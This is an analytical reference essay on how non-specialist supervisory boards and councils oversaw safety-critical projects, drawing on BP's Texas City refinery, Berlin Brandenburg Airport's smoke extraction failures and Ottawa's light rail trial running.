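# How well non-specialist supervisory boards oversee safety-critical engineering projects

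## What a supervisory board does and how it learns of a safety gap

A supervisory board sits above the management of a company or public project. It appoints the managers, receives their reports and can overrule them, but it does not run the work. Airports, railways, dams, mines and aircraft programmes usually have such a body, called a supervisory board, board of directors or council. Many of its members are non-specialists, meaning politicians, civil servants, lawyers or business people with no training or working experience in the technology. The best-known example is Berlin Brandenburg Airport, where ministers and a mayor supervised the building of a fire protection system.

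These projects are safety-critical because a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. The board's hardest task is to notice a safety gap, which is a difference between the protection a system has and the protection it needs or its managers say it has. Some non-specialist boards have noticed these gaps in time and others have not, and people have long disagreed about how much technical knowledge on the board would have helped.

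### Three kinds of board and one source of information

By law, a German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which supervises the management board but may not take over running the company. According to the Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025), only the supervisory board can appoint and dismiss the managers, and the company's articles cannot transfer that power to the shareholders' meeting. Another edition gives the supervisory board's size as three to 21 members, or 12, 16 or 20 where employees hold as many seats as shareholders.

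The supervisory board has strong formal rights to information. *Information Rights and Duties of the Management Board and Supervisory Board*, by the law firm Rose & Partner, explains that management must by law report to the board regularly. Any single member can demand a further report for the whole board, and management cannot refuse by citing trade secrets. Rose & Partner's *The Supervisory Board of the AG in Germany* adds that the board may inspect all business documents, have experts examine them, and require its prior approval for major decisions.

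British and American companies usually have a single board instead, made up of one or more executives and non-executive directors, who hold no management post. The people who wrote the board's papers are then in the room when the others discuss them. BP, the British oil company, had a board of this kind. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former US Secretary of State James Baker, described how BP's board delegated management to the chief executive within written limits. One limit barred the chief executive from permitting unsafe treatment of people working for the group. A board committee checked whether the executives kept to the limits on safety, relying mainly on management's reports.

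An elected council may oversee a public project. Councillors vote on the budget and the main contracts, often in open session, and they answer to voters. A new railway is one item on an agenda that also includes roads, housing and policing. The council's powers over the railway depend on local statute and on the contracts the council has signed.

In all these arrangements, supervision is normally part-time work. Company board members have other jobs and meet a few times a year; councillors may meet more often but spend only part of a meeting on the project. Supervision is part-time because a board that met every week and gathered its own facts would become a second management, with nobody supervising it. But this means members know mostly what management knew and chose to put in the board papers. A right to inspect documents can help them learn more, but a member has to suspect something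 before asking for the relevant document.

### Knowledge, political appointment and independence

Board members may lack technical knowledge, be political appointees, or lack independence or time. Each of these can occur without the others, though critics of a failed board often treat them as one problem. A minister may be an engineer. Frank Bowman, an admiral who sat on the Baker Panel, had studied nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and held a government post running the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. A retired refinery manager on an oil company's board knows the plant but may owe the seat to the chief executive, or may have spent a career defending the practice now in question. A banker with no ties to management may sit on six other boards and first see the safety papers on the morning of the meeting.

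The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Advice or training can supply missing knowledge, but it does not make a dependent member independent, and an overcommitted member mainly needs to sit on fewer boards. The distinction also limits what a single case can prove. If a board of politicians missed a safety gap, a board of engineers might have missed it too, because the politicians may have lacked time or management may have kept the gap from them.

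### Four steps from a gap to a decision

For a board to close a safety gap, someone must discover it, someone must report it to the board, and the members must understand the report and act on it. This reference sorts its cases by these four steps, which are its own scheme and not an established theory.

Suppose a dam's spillway gate jams partway open. Discovery fails if nobody tests the gate under full water pressure. Reporting fails if the maintenance crew knows about the fault but the board's quarterly paper mentions only "ongoing gate works". Understanding fails if the paper says the gate opens to 60 per cent but no member realises that the largest flood the dam must survive requires a fully open gate. Action fails if members understand all of this but still fill the reservoir on schedule because a delay would cost too much.

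A board member who knows dams would help most with understanding what the board is told, and might also notice that the quarterly paper was oddly thin, but could do little about a fault that nobody has found. It is hard to say how often faults go unfound, but Human Factors 101's *Safety leadership*, a practitioner's guide rather than a statistical study, says that in most major accidents someone in the organisation already had information about weak barriers.

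A board can get such information through independent assurance, which is checking by people who do not answer to the management being checked and who report directly to the board. An engineering firm meets neither condition if management hires it and then summarises its findings. Who pays matters less. The head of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, acknowledged in the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* that BP funded the Baker Panel. BP could also comment on the draft for factual accuracy, but the panel alone decided what to publish, and its findings strongly criticised BP.

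Assurance produces knowledge, but someone also needs stop authority, the legal or contractual power to prevent a system from being opened, operated or released. A building authority that can refuse an occupancy permit has this power, as does a regulator that can withhold a licence. A supervisory board has a version of it over decisions that need the board's consent. Specialists who can only advise must rely on somebody else to act, and even a formal stopping point doesn't work if people skip it. At BP's refinery in Texas City, that point was a safety review before start-up, which would have cleared non-essential workers from the area. The refinery's managers did not carry it out in March 2005.

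### Texas City: good injury figures, failing barriers

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a processing unit after maintenance. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while none flowed out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a 1950s vent stack that neither BP nor the previous owner had connected to a flare. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The blast killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed about 120 feet away, and injured another 180 people.

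The refinery's injury rate had been very low. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which are frequent and hurt one person at a time. Barriers against an explosion, such as level gauges, relief valves, inspections and trained operators, can decay for years without hurting anyone. The absence of catastrophes is not much better as evidence of safety. A plant with a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If neglect doubles the yearly chance to 4 per cent, the plant still has about a 66 per cent chance of doing so, so ten years without a catastrophe is rather weak evidence that a board's plant has the lower risk.

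A board needs major-hazard indicators, which measure how well the barriers are working. Some are "leading", such as the share of equipment inspections that engineers complete on time, and others are "lagging", such as leaks and near misses. The Texas City refinery had both kinds, and they were getting worse. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, escapes of material from pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004. The closure rate for outstanding process safety tasks, which are meant to prevent fires, explosions and releases, fell from 95 to 79 per cent. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the fall came after the measure was dropped from the bonus formula.

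Two messages from the last fortnight show how far the two kinds of measure had diverged. The refinery's safety plan of 15 March warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP's refining executives had considered intervening, but held off because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating on sites where they were high and so giving less attention to rare, catastrophic accidents.

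Discovery had only partly failed, because people at the refinery knew that the plant was dangerous in general. Managers were less aware of the particular hazard. Over five years, the liquid had risen beyond the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and nobody had reported it or reviewed the computer records.

Much of the remaining safety information was lost before it reached the board in London. According to the Baker Panel, each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report, the refining organisation merged these into one, the next level up merged that with reports from its other businesses, and a group summary went to the board's committee. Two levels above the refinery, the reports no longer gave separate figures for Texas City.

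The panel found that the reports the committee received for 1999 to 2005 covered more than injury counts. They also described serious accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, plant failures at Texas City, and staff disregarding safety rules. In the report for 2002, management promised to track overdue inspections and leaks, but later reports gave no results for either. For 2003, management told the committee that a fall in major incidents from 63 to 37 was a sign that its new risk plans were working. The panel thought this showed a misunderstanding, because such accidents are too rare for year-to-year comparisons to mean much. Meanwhile, the injury figures kept improving, and in the report for 2005 management wrote that performance "excluding the Texas City incident" was in line with the improving trend.

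The two inquiries appear to conflict over whether safety reports covered the refinery's accidents in 2004. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the reports that went to executives and the board did not mention the three major accidents that year. Yet an extract that the Baker Panel printed from the committee's report for 2003 refers to a Texas City fire in early 2004. The investigators may have been reading different series of reports. The panel never met the directors. It worked from the reports, parts of the committee's minutes, a presentation by the company secretary and interviews with executives, so what the directors asked is largely unknown. In a speech reported by Claims Journal, Carolyn Merritt said that the executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits and risk information. The published evidence does not establish whether the information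 failed to reach them or they failed to understand it or act on it. It shows more clearly that the committee heard of much the same weaknesses three years in a row and had no measure of whether management's remedies were working.

### Expertise at the table, or independence and good questions

The two inquiries also drew different lessons about the board. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that no BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and it asked BP to appoint a non-executive director who did. The committee's papers support this recommendation. Someone who had managed major hazards would have known that the drop from 63 to 37 proved little, and might well have asked what had happened to the promised figures on leaks and inspections.

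BP assigned several directors to oversee process safety and adopted indicators such as fires, leaks and overdue inspections. Although these steps did not follow the request exactly, the agency accepted them in 2016 as an adequate alternative, as it recounts in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

The other view is that boards need independence, persistent questions and outside advice more than they need engineers. The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor to report to it annually for at least five years. Tom Krause, drawing on his experience with boards in hazardous industries, argues in *Needed* that directors are reassured by low incident rates and rarely see the data relevant to catastrophic risk. Directors without an engineering degree could follow his advice to open every meeting with the latest findings on safety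 culture, including how easily staff can pass bad news upwards, and to demand leading indicators from every level of the company.

Appointing a specialist director and relying on lay directors to ask good questions both have drawbacks. Reliance on injury figures was common across the refining industry in 2005, so a director recruited from it might have relied on them too. Refiners had no common standard for major-hazard indicators until April 2010, and the one they then adopted reserves two of its four tiers for use inside individual plants, where a board will not see them unless it asks. A specialist also knows one technology, while an oil company runs wells and pipelines as well as refineries, and the other directors may stop thinking about a subject once there is an expert in the room. A layperson who asks a good question about progress may still accept a misleading answer, such as the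 fall from 63 major incidents to 37.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a board needs some knowledge of safety. The Baker Panel, for example, urged BP's board to consider having every director understand the main process safety issues of the business, and giving at least one director the job of challenging how the company governs them. The disagreement is over whether a voting member must have the knowledge or whether the board can rely on others for it, in which case the board still has to recognise when it needs their help.

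## Berlin Brandenburg Airport: ministers and a mayor supervising a fire protection system

The supervisory board of Berlin's airport company had a single construction site to oversee, on the edge of the city where many of its members worked, whereas BP's directors supervised distant refineries through several layers of reports. The board still kept to an opening date of 3 June 2012 until management abandoned that date less than four weeks beforehand because the terminal's fire protection system was not ready.

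Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg was building one large airport to replace Tegel and the old terminal at Schönefeld. According to the company's *Geschäftsbericht 2011*, those two airports handled 24 million passengers that year. The states of Berlin and Brandenburg each owned 37 per cent of the company and the federal government owned 26 per cent. Construction began in September 2006 with a budget of about €2 billion, and by mid-2014 the head of the company put the total cost at €5.4 billion. The airport was due to open on 30 October 2011, but the board moved the date repeatedly.

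| New opening date | When the board set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2012 | June 2010 | Management gave it up in May 2012 |
| 17 March 2013 | May 2012 | The board dropped it in September 2012 |
| 27 October 2013 | September 2012 | Management gave it up in January 2013 |
| October 2020 | December 2017 | The airport opened |

Most of the evidence on the years before 2013 comes from *Mitteilung an das Ministerium der Finanzen des Landes Brandenburg über die Prüfung* (2015), a report by the Landesrechnungshof, Brandenburg's court of audit. The auditors examined how the state's finance ministry acted as part-owner of the airport between June 2010 and February 2013, which also required them to judge the managers and the board. The Green group in the state parliament put the report online. The auditors called its findings provisional because the ministry had answered a draft of most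 chapters but had not yet commented on the finished text. They worked mainly from the ministry's files, so they would have missed much of what board members asked or learned in conversation.

Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, set up its own inquiry into what caused the delays and overruns and who was responsible. The two parties then governing Berlin held five of the committee's nine seats, and the mayor who led that government had chaired the airport's board.

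### A system that depended on its controls

Smoke can kill people in a large terminal long before the fire reaches them. A smoke extraction system has to remove smoke from the burning area and keep it out of the escape routes. When a detector raises the alarm, the controls must identify the affected part of the building, start the right fans, open some dampers (flaps inside the ducts) and close others. They must also let in fresh air to replace what the fans remove. If the wrong damper opens, the fans may draw smoke towards people trying to leave.

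Berlin's smoke extraction matrix linked the fire alarm centre to the extraction controls and specified what each component should do. The building's automation then had to move the components into position. Every fan and damper could pass its own test while the system as a whole failed, so a separate fire safety expert had to check how the installations worked together. A board member touring the terminal might notice an unfinished wall but not a missing connection between the alarm and the fans.

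Late design changes made the controls harder to finish. The company's account of these changes appears in Deutscher Bundestag's *Transparenz bei der Aufklärung der Brandschutzprobleme am geplanten Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg* (2012), the federal government's answer to a question from Green members of the national parliament. New European security rules and the addition of two pavilions from 2010 onwards had made smoke extraction much more complex, especially in the main hall, and had affected the connections to other safety systems. Work on fire protection fell behind from mid-2011. The company tried to catch up by reordering and accelerating the work, but failed.

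### Ministers, officials and employee representatives

Klaus Wowereit, Berlin's mayor, chaired the airport's supervisory board until January 2013. Brandenburg's premier, finance minister and economics minister held three of the state's four seats. The federal government sent two state secretaries, the most senior officials below a minister. Works councils and trade unions supplied further members.

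Brandenburg's constitution generally bars ministers from the boards of commercial companies unless the state parliament allows an exception, partly so that they can devote themselves to governing. The auditors remarked that at the airport the exception had become the rule. They accepted that political experience and seniority were useful on the board of such a prominent public company. But they thought the state should also have appointed outsiders who knew large construction projects, finance and company organisation, had enough time and were willing to assert themselves. They also suggested paying members according to the work involved.

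The auditors criticised the board for meeting too seldom in the year after June 2010 and for leaving unreasonably long gaps between meetings late in 2011. The board's project committee, which was meant to follow construction more closely, did not meet between June 2011 and April 2012, which was most of the period in which the fire protection work fell behind.

Before each round of meetings, members received several hundred pages, including a quarterly progress report of about 80 pages. In this report, the company and the project management firm it had hired used traffic-light colours to show how they judged the state of each part of the project. A non-specialist would struggle to tell whether an amber rating for smoke extraction meant that a contractor was two weeks late or that nobody yet knew how to connect the alarm to the fans. The auditors found the reports opaque and in places implausible.

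The owners could have made up for a weak board, because only their meeting could give management binding instructions. Between June 2010 and February 2013 their representatives met ten times, for between two and 44 minutes each time and about two hours in total. The finance ministry explained that the representatives prepared their decisions around the board meetings. The auditors considered this reasonable for a company running to plan, but not for the airport company.

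Brandenburg's arrangements made independent scrutiny harder still. From March 2011 a state secretary represented the state as owner, while her superior, the finance minister, sat on the board whose work she was supposed to assess. The same unit briefed them both. If she had criticised the board's supervision, she would have been criticising her own minister and advice her officials had helped to prepare. She attended neither the shareholder meetings nor the board meetings in person.

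### The planner that checked its own design

A terminal of this size needs a general design that the authority can base a permit on, and then a detailed design that contractors can build from. Someone also has to check the drawings and supervise construction. By January 2008 a single planning consortium, pg bbi, had all of these jobs.

Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg (2015) traced how this came about. The consortium had been the general planner since 2005. When the company wanted to make it the construction supervisor as well, a rival bidder objected, and the state's procurement tribunal ruled for the rival in November 2006. A higher court overturned the ruling in May 2007, but assumed that an unrelated general contractor would produce the detailed design, so the consortium would be checking somebody else's work.

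That assumption soon proved wrong. In October 2007 the company rejected all four bids from general contractors as uneconomic. It then advertised the detailed design separately and expressly asked the consortium not to bid. Only one firm made an offer, which the company found unacceptable on cost and timing. Under heavy time pressure, the company negotiated with the consortium after all and gave it the contract.

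The contract was worth €20 million to €25 million, so it needed the board's consent. Progress reports to the board in May and August 2007 had already covered the litigation. In October the board authorised management to go ahead with the detailed design, without naming a bidder, and in December it agreed to decide in writing between meetings if necessary. Management explained the award to the finance committee in April 2008 and reported it to the full board eight days later. The auditors found no record that the board had approved the specific contract or that any member had asked about the consortium checking its own drawings.

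The board could have noticed this gap without understanding smoke extraction. Lawyers, accountants and senior civil servants all know that people should not audit their own work, and the court had set out the problem in writing. But the facts reached the board in pieces over almost a year, which may be why nobody connected them. An engineer might have realised sooner how much the terminal depended on the detailed design, but the board already knew enough to object.

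Officials in the Brandenburg premier's office identified the accumulation of tasks as a problem in a note in June 2010. The board did not discuss it until 16 May 2012, after the opening planned for that June had been called off. At that meeting, the finance minister called it a main cause of the delay, and someone pointed out that the board had agreed to it.

### What the board heard before April 2012

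When the board moved the opening to 3 June 2012, the new date depended on several conditions, according to its papers. By the end of August 2010, the consortium had to improve the detailed design, and the company had to reach agreements with its contractors to secure the timetable. No further design changes were allowed. Over the following months, several conditions were not met. In June 2011 management told the board that the authorities had imposed substantial extra requirements on the redesigned parts of the terminal, including its smoke extraction.

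The auditors traced the problems through the progress reports of September and November 2011 and that autumn's board and committee meetings. Cable routes needed extra work, and fire dampers and smoke ducts lacked approval. By the end of the year, in the auditors' view, anyone reading this material should have seriously doubted the June date. When a board member asked about the date in early December, management replied that it was still realistic, and the board accepted the answer. The auditors thought the board should instead have asked the construction firms how serious the problems were and whether anyone could solve them.

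In August 2012 the federal government told parliament that the supervisory board did not normally receive information from the contractors, because they worked for the airport company and their messages were part of its day-to-day business. Management had to give the board its own conclusions, but not the contractors' messages. Board members could still have used their legal right to have experts examine the company's documents.

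Management's conclusions could differ from those of the authorities, as they did in a dispute about the railway station under the terminal. In 2009, the state interior ministry approved the airport's own fire brigade and made it responsible for the terminal, including the underground station and tunnel. According to Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg (2015), the ministry told the company several times in 2011 that this responsibility was unrestricted. In June and October of that year, management told the board that it considered the approval unclear and contradictory. To understand the risk, the board needed to hear from the ministry as well.

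### The interim plan and the people who stopped it

By January 2012 it was clear that the fully automatic link between the fire alarm and smoke extraction would not be ready for the opening. The planning consortium proposed a temporary "man-machine" arrangement, in which staff would operate part of the system by hand. According to the company, this required about 50 people working in shifts. Another 700 or so would stand by during the first days or weeks to deal manually with faults in the building's other controls. Under a rough plan, the system would be fully automated by the end of 2012, when the airport would already be in use.

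Manual operation can be safe in some buildings, and the company later used the same 50 people as a fire watch on the construction site. But in a crowded terminal, the operators would have had to locate the fire and trigger the right response quickly. Fire safety specialists had to judge whether they could do this reliably, as did the building authority of the Dahme-Spreewald district, which had to decide whether the terminal could open before it was complete.

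A fire protection task force met on 29 February 2012 with the authority, the independent fire safety expert, the planning consortium, the company and officials from the Brandenburg premier's office. The federal government's two board members were not part of it and first learned from the papers for the 20 April board meeting that the automatic system would not be ready. By then, three months had passed since the consortium's proposal, and the opening was 44 days away.

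The premier sat on the board, so his officials knew about the interim plan about seven weeks before his federal colleagues did. The company cited these officials' presence when parliament asked how the board had first learned of the plan. Political appointment could give a member access to technical information that an outside engineer on the board would not have had. But the board had no reliable way to share what one member's staff knew with the other members.

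On 20 April several members asked whether the June date was safe. Management assured them that it was, and the board concluded that the airport could open on time. The federal government later defended its representatives, saying that neither management nor the consortium had raised concerns and that only the building authority could decide whether the plan was acceptable. This second point suggests that the board should have asked what the authority thought of the plan. A member with no knowledge of fire engineering could have asked this and requested the answer in writing. The task force had met the day before, with the authority present.

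The consortium announced on 7 May that it would not sign the certificate of completion. The building authority then definitively rejected the interim plan, and that day and the next, management told the state governments and part of the board that the opening would not go ahead. According to the federal government, however, the authority had already told the company in late April that it could not accept the plan. If that is right, management knew for at least a week before it informed the board. In both accounts, the authority rejected the plan after the board had endorsed the opening date.

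The auditors credited the consortium and the building authority with preventing the opening of a questionable makeshift airport. The opening required the authority's permission and the consortium's signature. The consortium was an unlikely source of protection, since it had designed the terminal, supervised its own drawings and proposed the interim plan. It may have changed course because a completion certificate makes whoever signs it answerable for a specific claim, whereas nobody had asked it to sign for the traffic-light ratings.

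### The finance ministry's reply

The finance ministry in effect accused the auditors of judging with hindsight. In its reply, which Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg (2015) printed beside the auditors' answers, the ministry said that the danger to the June date had not been apparent from the board meetings or from management's statements. It added that a controller working for the owners had not questioned the date as late as 21 March 2012. It also cited the auditors' own finding that neither management nor the main contractors had clearly told the board or the ministry how serious the problems were.

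Much of this is true. The auditors agreed that none of those involved had called the June opening impossible, and said they had judged the ministry only on information it had or could have obtained at the time. The controller's failure to object also suggests that independence alone does not ensure effective oversight. The controller was an accounting firm that the owners, as guarantors of the airport's loans, had hired to monitor their financial risk. It did not depend on the airport's management, but it still did not object to the June date three weeks after the fire protection task force had begun to meet.

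The ministry's defence explains why the board didn't know the scale of the problem better than it explains the board's passivity. Members did not know how far the smoke controls were from completion. But they knew that conditions for the opening date had not been met, that the authorities had added requirements for smoke extraction, and that management had already abandoned one opening date. In April they learned that the automatic system would not be ready at all. They had enough reason to question the contractors, the authority or an outside engineer, even if they could not have predicted the answers. The board came close to conceding this on 16 May 2012, when it noted that some distrust would have been very appropriate after the experience of 2010.

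The ministry also argued that technical construction questions were outside its responsibilities. The auditors replied that an owner cannot divide its duties this way when the building project is the main threat to the company. They pointed out that the ministry had named the technical progress reports as one of its main sources of information.

A law firm that examined the liability of managers and board members in 2013 found breaches of duty by management but none by board members. The auditors gave several reasons for treating this finding as weak evidence. People at the company had compiled the facts, and an accounting firm selected by the board had checked them, with only a month for each of its two reports. The files contained little about how board members had reacted to bad news, so the lawyers relied heavily on what a few members remembered.

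### More meetings and two more failed dates

After May 2012 the board and its committees supervised much more actively, meeting far more often and questioning management in detail. Members heard directly from the construction firms in June and August, and management began to supplement its quarterly reports with monthly ones (Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg, 2015). In 2015 the city's government told Delius, a member of the Berlin parliament, that the more frequent meetings alone had increased the interior senator's preparation for the board (Delius, 2015, *BER-Debakel CXXVIII*).

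The additional effort did not produce a realistic timetable. On 16 and 17 May, little more than a week after the cancellation, the board chose 17 March 2013 as the new opening date. At the same meetings it backed management's plan to end the consortium's contracts and removed the technical managing director. It had therefore committed to finishing within ten months without the people who knew the design best. The auditors thought the board should first have asked the contractors and outside experts to confirm that the date was feasible.

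A senior employee of the company soon questioned the project's organisation and the March date. The auditors criticised how the finance ministry treated this employee, which they thought did nothing to encourage others to speak up. A new technical managing director started on 1 August and concluded that the airport could not open in March. On 7 September, after giving the owners three days' notice of the meeting, the company and its board chose 27 October 2013 as the new opening date. The auditors again doubted that the board had taken enough care.

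This time, according to Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's *Pressemitteilungen 2013* (2013), two board members joined the technical managing director on 18 December 2012 to meet Siemens and Bosch, the firms responsible for the smoke controls and fire alarm components. The discussion showed that the October opening date had become riskier. Management spent until 4 January checking whether it could still meet that date, then abandoned it without setting a new one.

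The remaining fault concerned the air that had to flow in as the fans drew smoke out. In Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wer ist für das Chaos bei der Hard- und Software bei der*, the city's government said that hot-smoke tests, which ran until early January 2013, had shown that the control of this air needed changing. The auditors blamed the division of the air controls between firms, whose systems turned out to be incompatible, but the city's government insisted that the connection between Bosch's components and Siemens's smoke controls worked. Only a test of the combined system exposed the airflow problem, and the board had set the October date before those results were in.

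The board had planned to appoint an outside controller, whose independent assurance would have helped members judge technical and financial questions. It abandoned the plan in April 2013, mainly because the company had appointed or was about to appoint new managers. The auditors considered this a serious mistake. Even if new managers run a project better, they do not help the board check what management tells it.

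### From 2017 to the opening

The board that finally met its opening date had a different makeup but still included politicians. Land Brandenburg's *Übersicht Aufsichtsratsmitglieder*, from about 2017, lists Berlin's mayor, by then Michael Müller, as chair and the city's justice and culture senators as members. Brandenburg had replaced its ministers with two state secretaries, the head of a chamber of commerce and an executive of the state's development bank. In February 2017, employees gained as many seats as the owners, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. A professor of construction also joined that year.

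Specialists still did not lead the board after the professor arrived. In 2019 a state secretary chaired its project committee, and serving or former state secretaries led its personnel, finance and executive committees. The advice the board sought may have been a more important change. In December 2017 it set the opening for October 2020 after consulting outside experts and TÜV Rheinland, a technical inspection company. In the foreword to Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's *Geschäftsbericht 2018*, the board describes detailed work with both and with the company's own specialists.

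*TÜV-Mängelliste und Eröffnungstermin des BER*, a question to the Berlin government on kleineAnfragen, cites press coverage of an internal TÜV status report from March 2019. The report reportedly listed 11,519 defects in the cables for emergency lighting and emergency power, almost four times the number previously given. The company had already replaced these cables once since 2012. The report also cast doubt on the 2020 opening date, though the airport did open at the end of October that year. Unlike a traffic-light rating, a count of defects lets a non-specialist ask each month how many remain and who has confirmed the repairs.

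The Berlin case cannot show how much a specialist board member or the inspectors contributed, because too much else had changed by the time the airport opened. Engelbert Lütke Daldrup, a Berlin state secretary with a doctorate in engineering, had moved from the supervisory board to the head of the company in 2017. The builders had worked on the terminal for several more years, and the faults in the smoke controls were already known. The board also allowed 34 months from its decision to the opening, whereas it had allowed ten months in May 2012 and less than 14 that September. Few passengers were flying when the airport opened because of the pandemic. The use of inspectors does, however, address one of the auditors' main criticisms of the earlier board.

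The company has kept the broader board. Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's *Corporate Governance Bericht 2022* lists 20 members, ten representing the owners and ten representing the employees. Two years after the opening, the board still had a committee for the airport project.

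## Ottawa and Washington: two public railways and the bodies above them

Berlin's supervisory board learned six weeks before the planned opening that the terminal's automatic smoke controls would not be ready. When Ottawa's new light railway was struggling in its final test in August 2019, officials agreed with the builder to make the test easier. The mayor and one councillor knew, but nobody told the rest of the city council.

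The Washington transit authority's board should have received regular reports on overdue safety work but did not ask for them. In June 2009, one of the authority's trains hit another, killing nine people. Twelve years later, after several reforms, a train derailed because of a wheel defect that a single department had known about for years.

### Ottawa's council and its contractor

Ottawa hired a consortium, Rideau Transit Group (RTG), to design, build and help finance a light rail line with a tunnel under the city centre, for a fixed price of C$2.1 billion. RTG would then maintain the line for 30 years, while the city's transit operator, OC Transpo, ran the trains. After two derailments in 2021, the province of Ontario appointed a judge, William Hourigan, to hold a public inquiry.

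The contract made supervision harder. *Report of the Ottawa Light Rail Transit Public Inquiry* (Hourigan, 2022) found that it left the city with little control over RTG's work and little insight into it. If RTG fell behind, the city could withhold money but could not direct the builders. In return, the city passed large risks to RTG. When a sinkhole opened in Rideau Street in 2016, the city avoided more than C$100 million in costs because RTG had accepted the risk of bad ground. The city told the inquiry that the arrangement had worked well.

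Ottawa had never managed a light rail project this complex, and OC Transpo had never operated such a line. Advisers had recommended trains that other cities already used successfully, but the city chose what was essentially a new model from Alstom. One of the city's consultants said Ottawa "took one for the team".

RTG was supposed to have the line ready by 24 May 2018. It missed that date and several later ones, and Hourigan found that RTG and its construction company had given the city dates they knew to be unrealistic. City staff did not always accept these dates. John Manconi, who ran the city's transportation department, once correctly disputed RTG's latest date at a committee meeting. Hourigan concluded that staff had generally kept the council properly informed up to the summer of 2019. Manconi had assured councillors that the city would not compromise on the final test.

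### Trial running and the lower pass mark

That test was trial running, in which the railway had to operate the planned service for 12 consecutive days before it could open. The contract set the number of days but no pass mark. A review team drawn from the city and RTG scored each day as a pass, a fail, a repeat or a restart, based mainly on the share of the scheduled distance that the trains covered.

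In 2017 the city and RTG had agreed that this share should average 96 per cent over the best nine of the 12 days. As trial running began in 2019, they agreed on a stricter standard of 98 per cent over all 12 days, with 15 double-car trains running at peak times. This matched the service RTG's contract would require.

The same service can pass under one rule and fail under the other. Suppose trains cover 97 per cent of their planned distance on nine of twelve days and 70 per cent on the other three. The 2017 rule excludes the three bad days, so the railway passes with 97 per cent. The 2019 rule includes them, so the average falls to about 90 per cent and the railway fails.

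Both sides badly wanted a pass. Mayor Jim Watson had announced a September opening. RTG was making extra payments because of the delay and stood to receive more than C$250 million once it finished the line and handed it over. In April 2019 the city had refused to accept that the line was substantially complete. It agreed in July, although significant problems remained.

The first three days of trial running went so badly that the review team suspended the test. On 7 August RTG's chief executive, Peter Lauch, emailed his partners that he expected that day's result to be a failure, and that RTG would need "another favour from the client" for the team to score it as a repeat and not a restart. He also wrote that Manconi wanted to know "what's in it for me" in exchange for a pass. Manconi denied saying this. Hourigan did not rule on the remark, but he found that Manconi, who was not on the review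 team, had discussed individual daily results with Lauch and created an appearance of interference.

The city and RTG then agreed to return to the 2017 criteria, which they confirmed in a letter of 16 August, and the railway passed. They also reduced the number of double-car trains RTG had to have available from 17 to 13. Some city witnesses said a September 2018 analysis had shown that passenger numbers would not require the full fleet. Hourigan did not believe this was why the city changed its mind 11 months later. Other witnesses, from both the city and RTG, said RTG had been struggling to get enough trains onto the line.

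There was some case for the lower standard. The two sides had agreed on it two years earlier, and a council that knew the results might have accepted a less reliable service for a while or opened the line gradually. RTG proposed a gradual opening, but the city rejected it because the contract entitled the city to a fully working railway from the first day.

### What officials told the council

Manconi prepared a memo on 31 July to tell councillors that the team had suspended the test. He testified that the city manager, Steve Kanellakos, told him not to send it. Meanwhile, Watson, several of his staff and Allan Hubley, the councillor who chaired the city's transit commission, received updates on the results through a WhatsApp group.

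Manconi, Kanellakos and Watson all explained to the inquiry that staff had promised to report to the council only once trial running was over. Hourigan found that no such promise existed. The city's internal documents said only that staff would inform the council once RTG had met all the requirements, which did not rule out reporting earlier. Staff had also sent brief updates on 7 and 16 August, and Watson acknowledged that the second was inconsistent with the supposed promise. Hourigan thought Manconi had revealed the real reason when he testified that he feared councillors would "ask too many questions".

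Kanellakos told the council on 23 August that trial running had ended. He did not mention the repeated early failures, the suspension or the change of criteria. He described the 98 per cent standard, which the city and RTG had agreed on, as a target RTG had hoped to reach. He conceded in testimony that this was inaccurate. Hourigan concluded that Kanellakos had deliberately misled the council, and that Watson, who had accurate information, had done nothing to correct him. CTV News' *'Unconscionable,' 'egregious:' Scathing Ottawa LRT inquiry report slams senior city staff, RTG* reports that Kanellakos resigned two days before the inquiry published its report.

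The evidence is strong because much of it comes from the officials' own messages and testimony. Technical knowledge on the council would have done little to prevent this failure. Any councillor could have understood that the pass mark had fallen from 98 to 96 per cent and that the three worst days no longer counted. An engineer on the council would have received the same misleading memorandum as everyone else. Members might have noticed that a 12-day test had lasted more than three weeks, but only if they knew when it had started.

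Some members of Berlin's board also knew less than others, but in Ottawa the mayor, who led the council, was among those who knew more and could easily have told his colleagues.

### The two derailments and their causes

The line opened in September 2019. The city withdrew the parallel bus service after three weeks, and faults in the doors, power supply and other equipment repeatedly interrupted the trains. Hourigan found that the city and RTG had known about some of these problems before the opening. The easier test therefore helps to explain why the railway was unreliable, but its connection with the derailments is much weaker.

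On 8 August 2021 an axle bearing failed on an empty train travelling at about 30 kilometres an hour, and a wheel came off. The operator grounded the fleet, Alstom inspected the other bearings, and the trains returned to service. On 19 September a train carrying 12 passengers derailed near Tremblay station when a motor gearbox fell off. The train travelled another 427 metres and destroyed a signal mast before it stopped. Nobody was hurt in either derailment, but the line stayed closed until 12 November.

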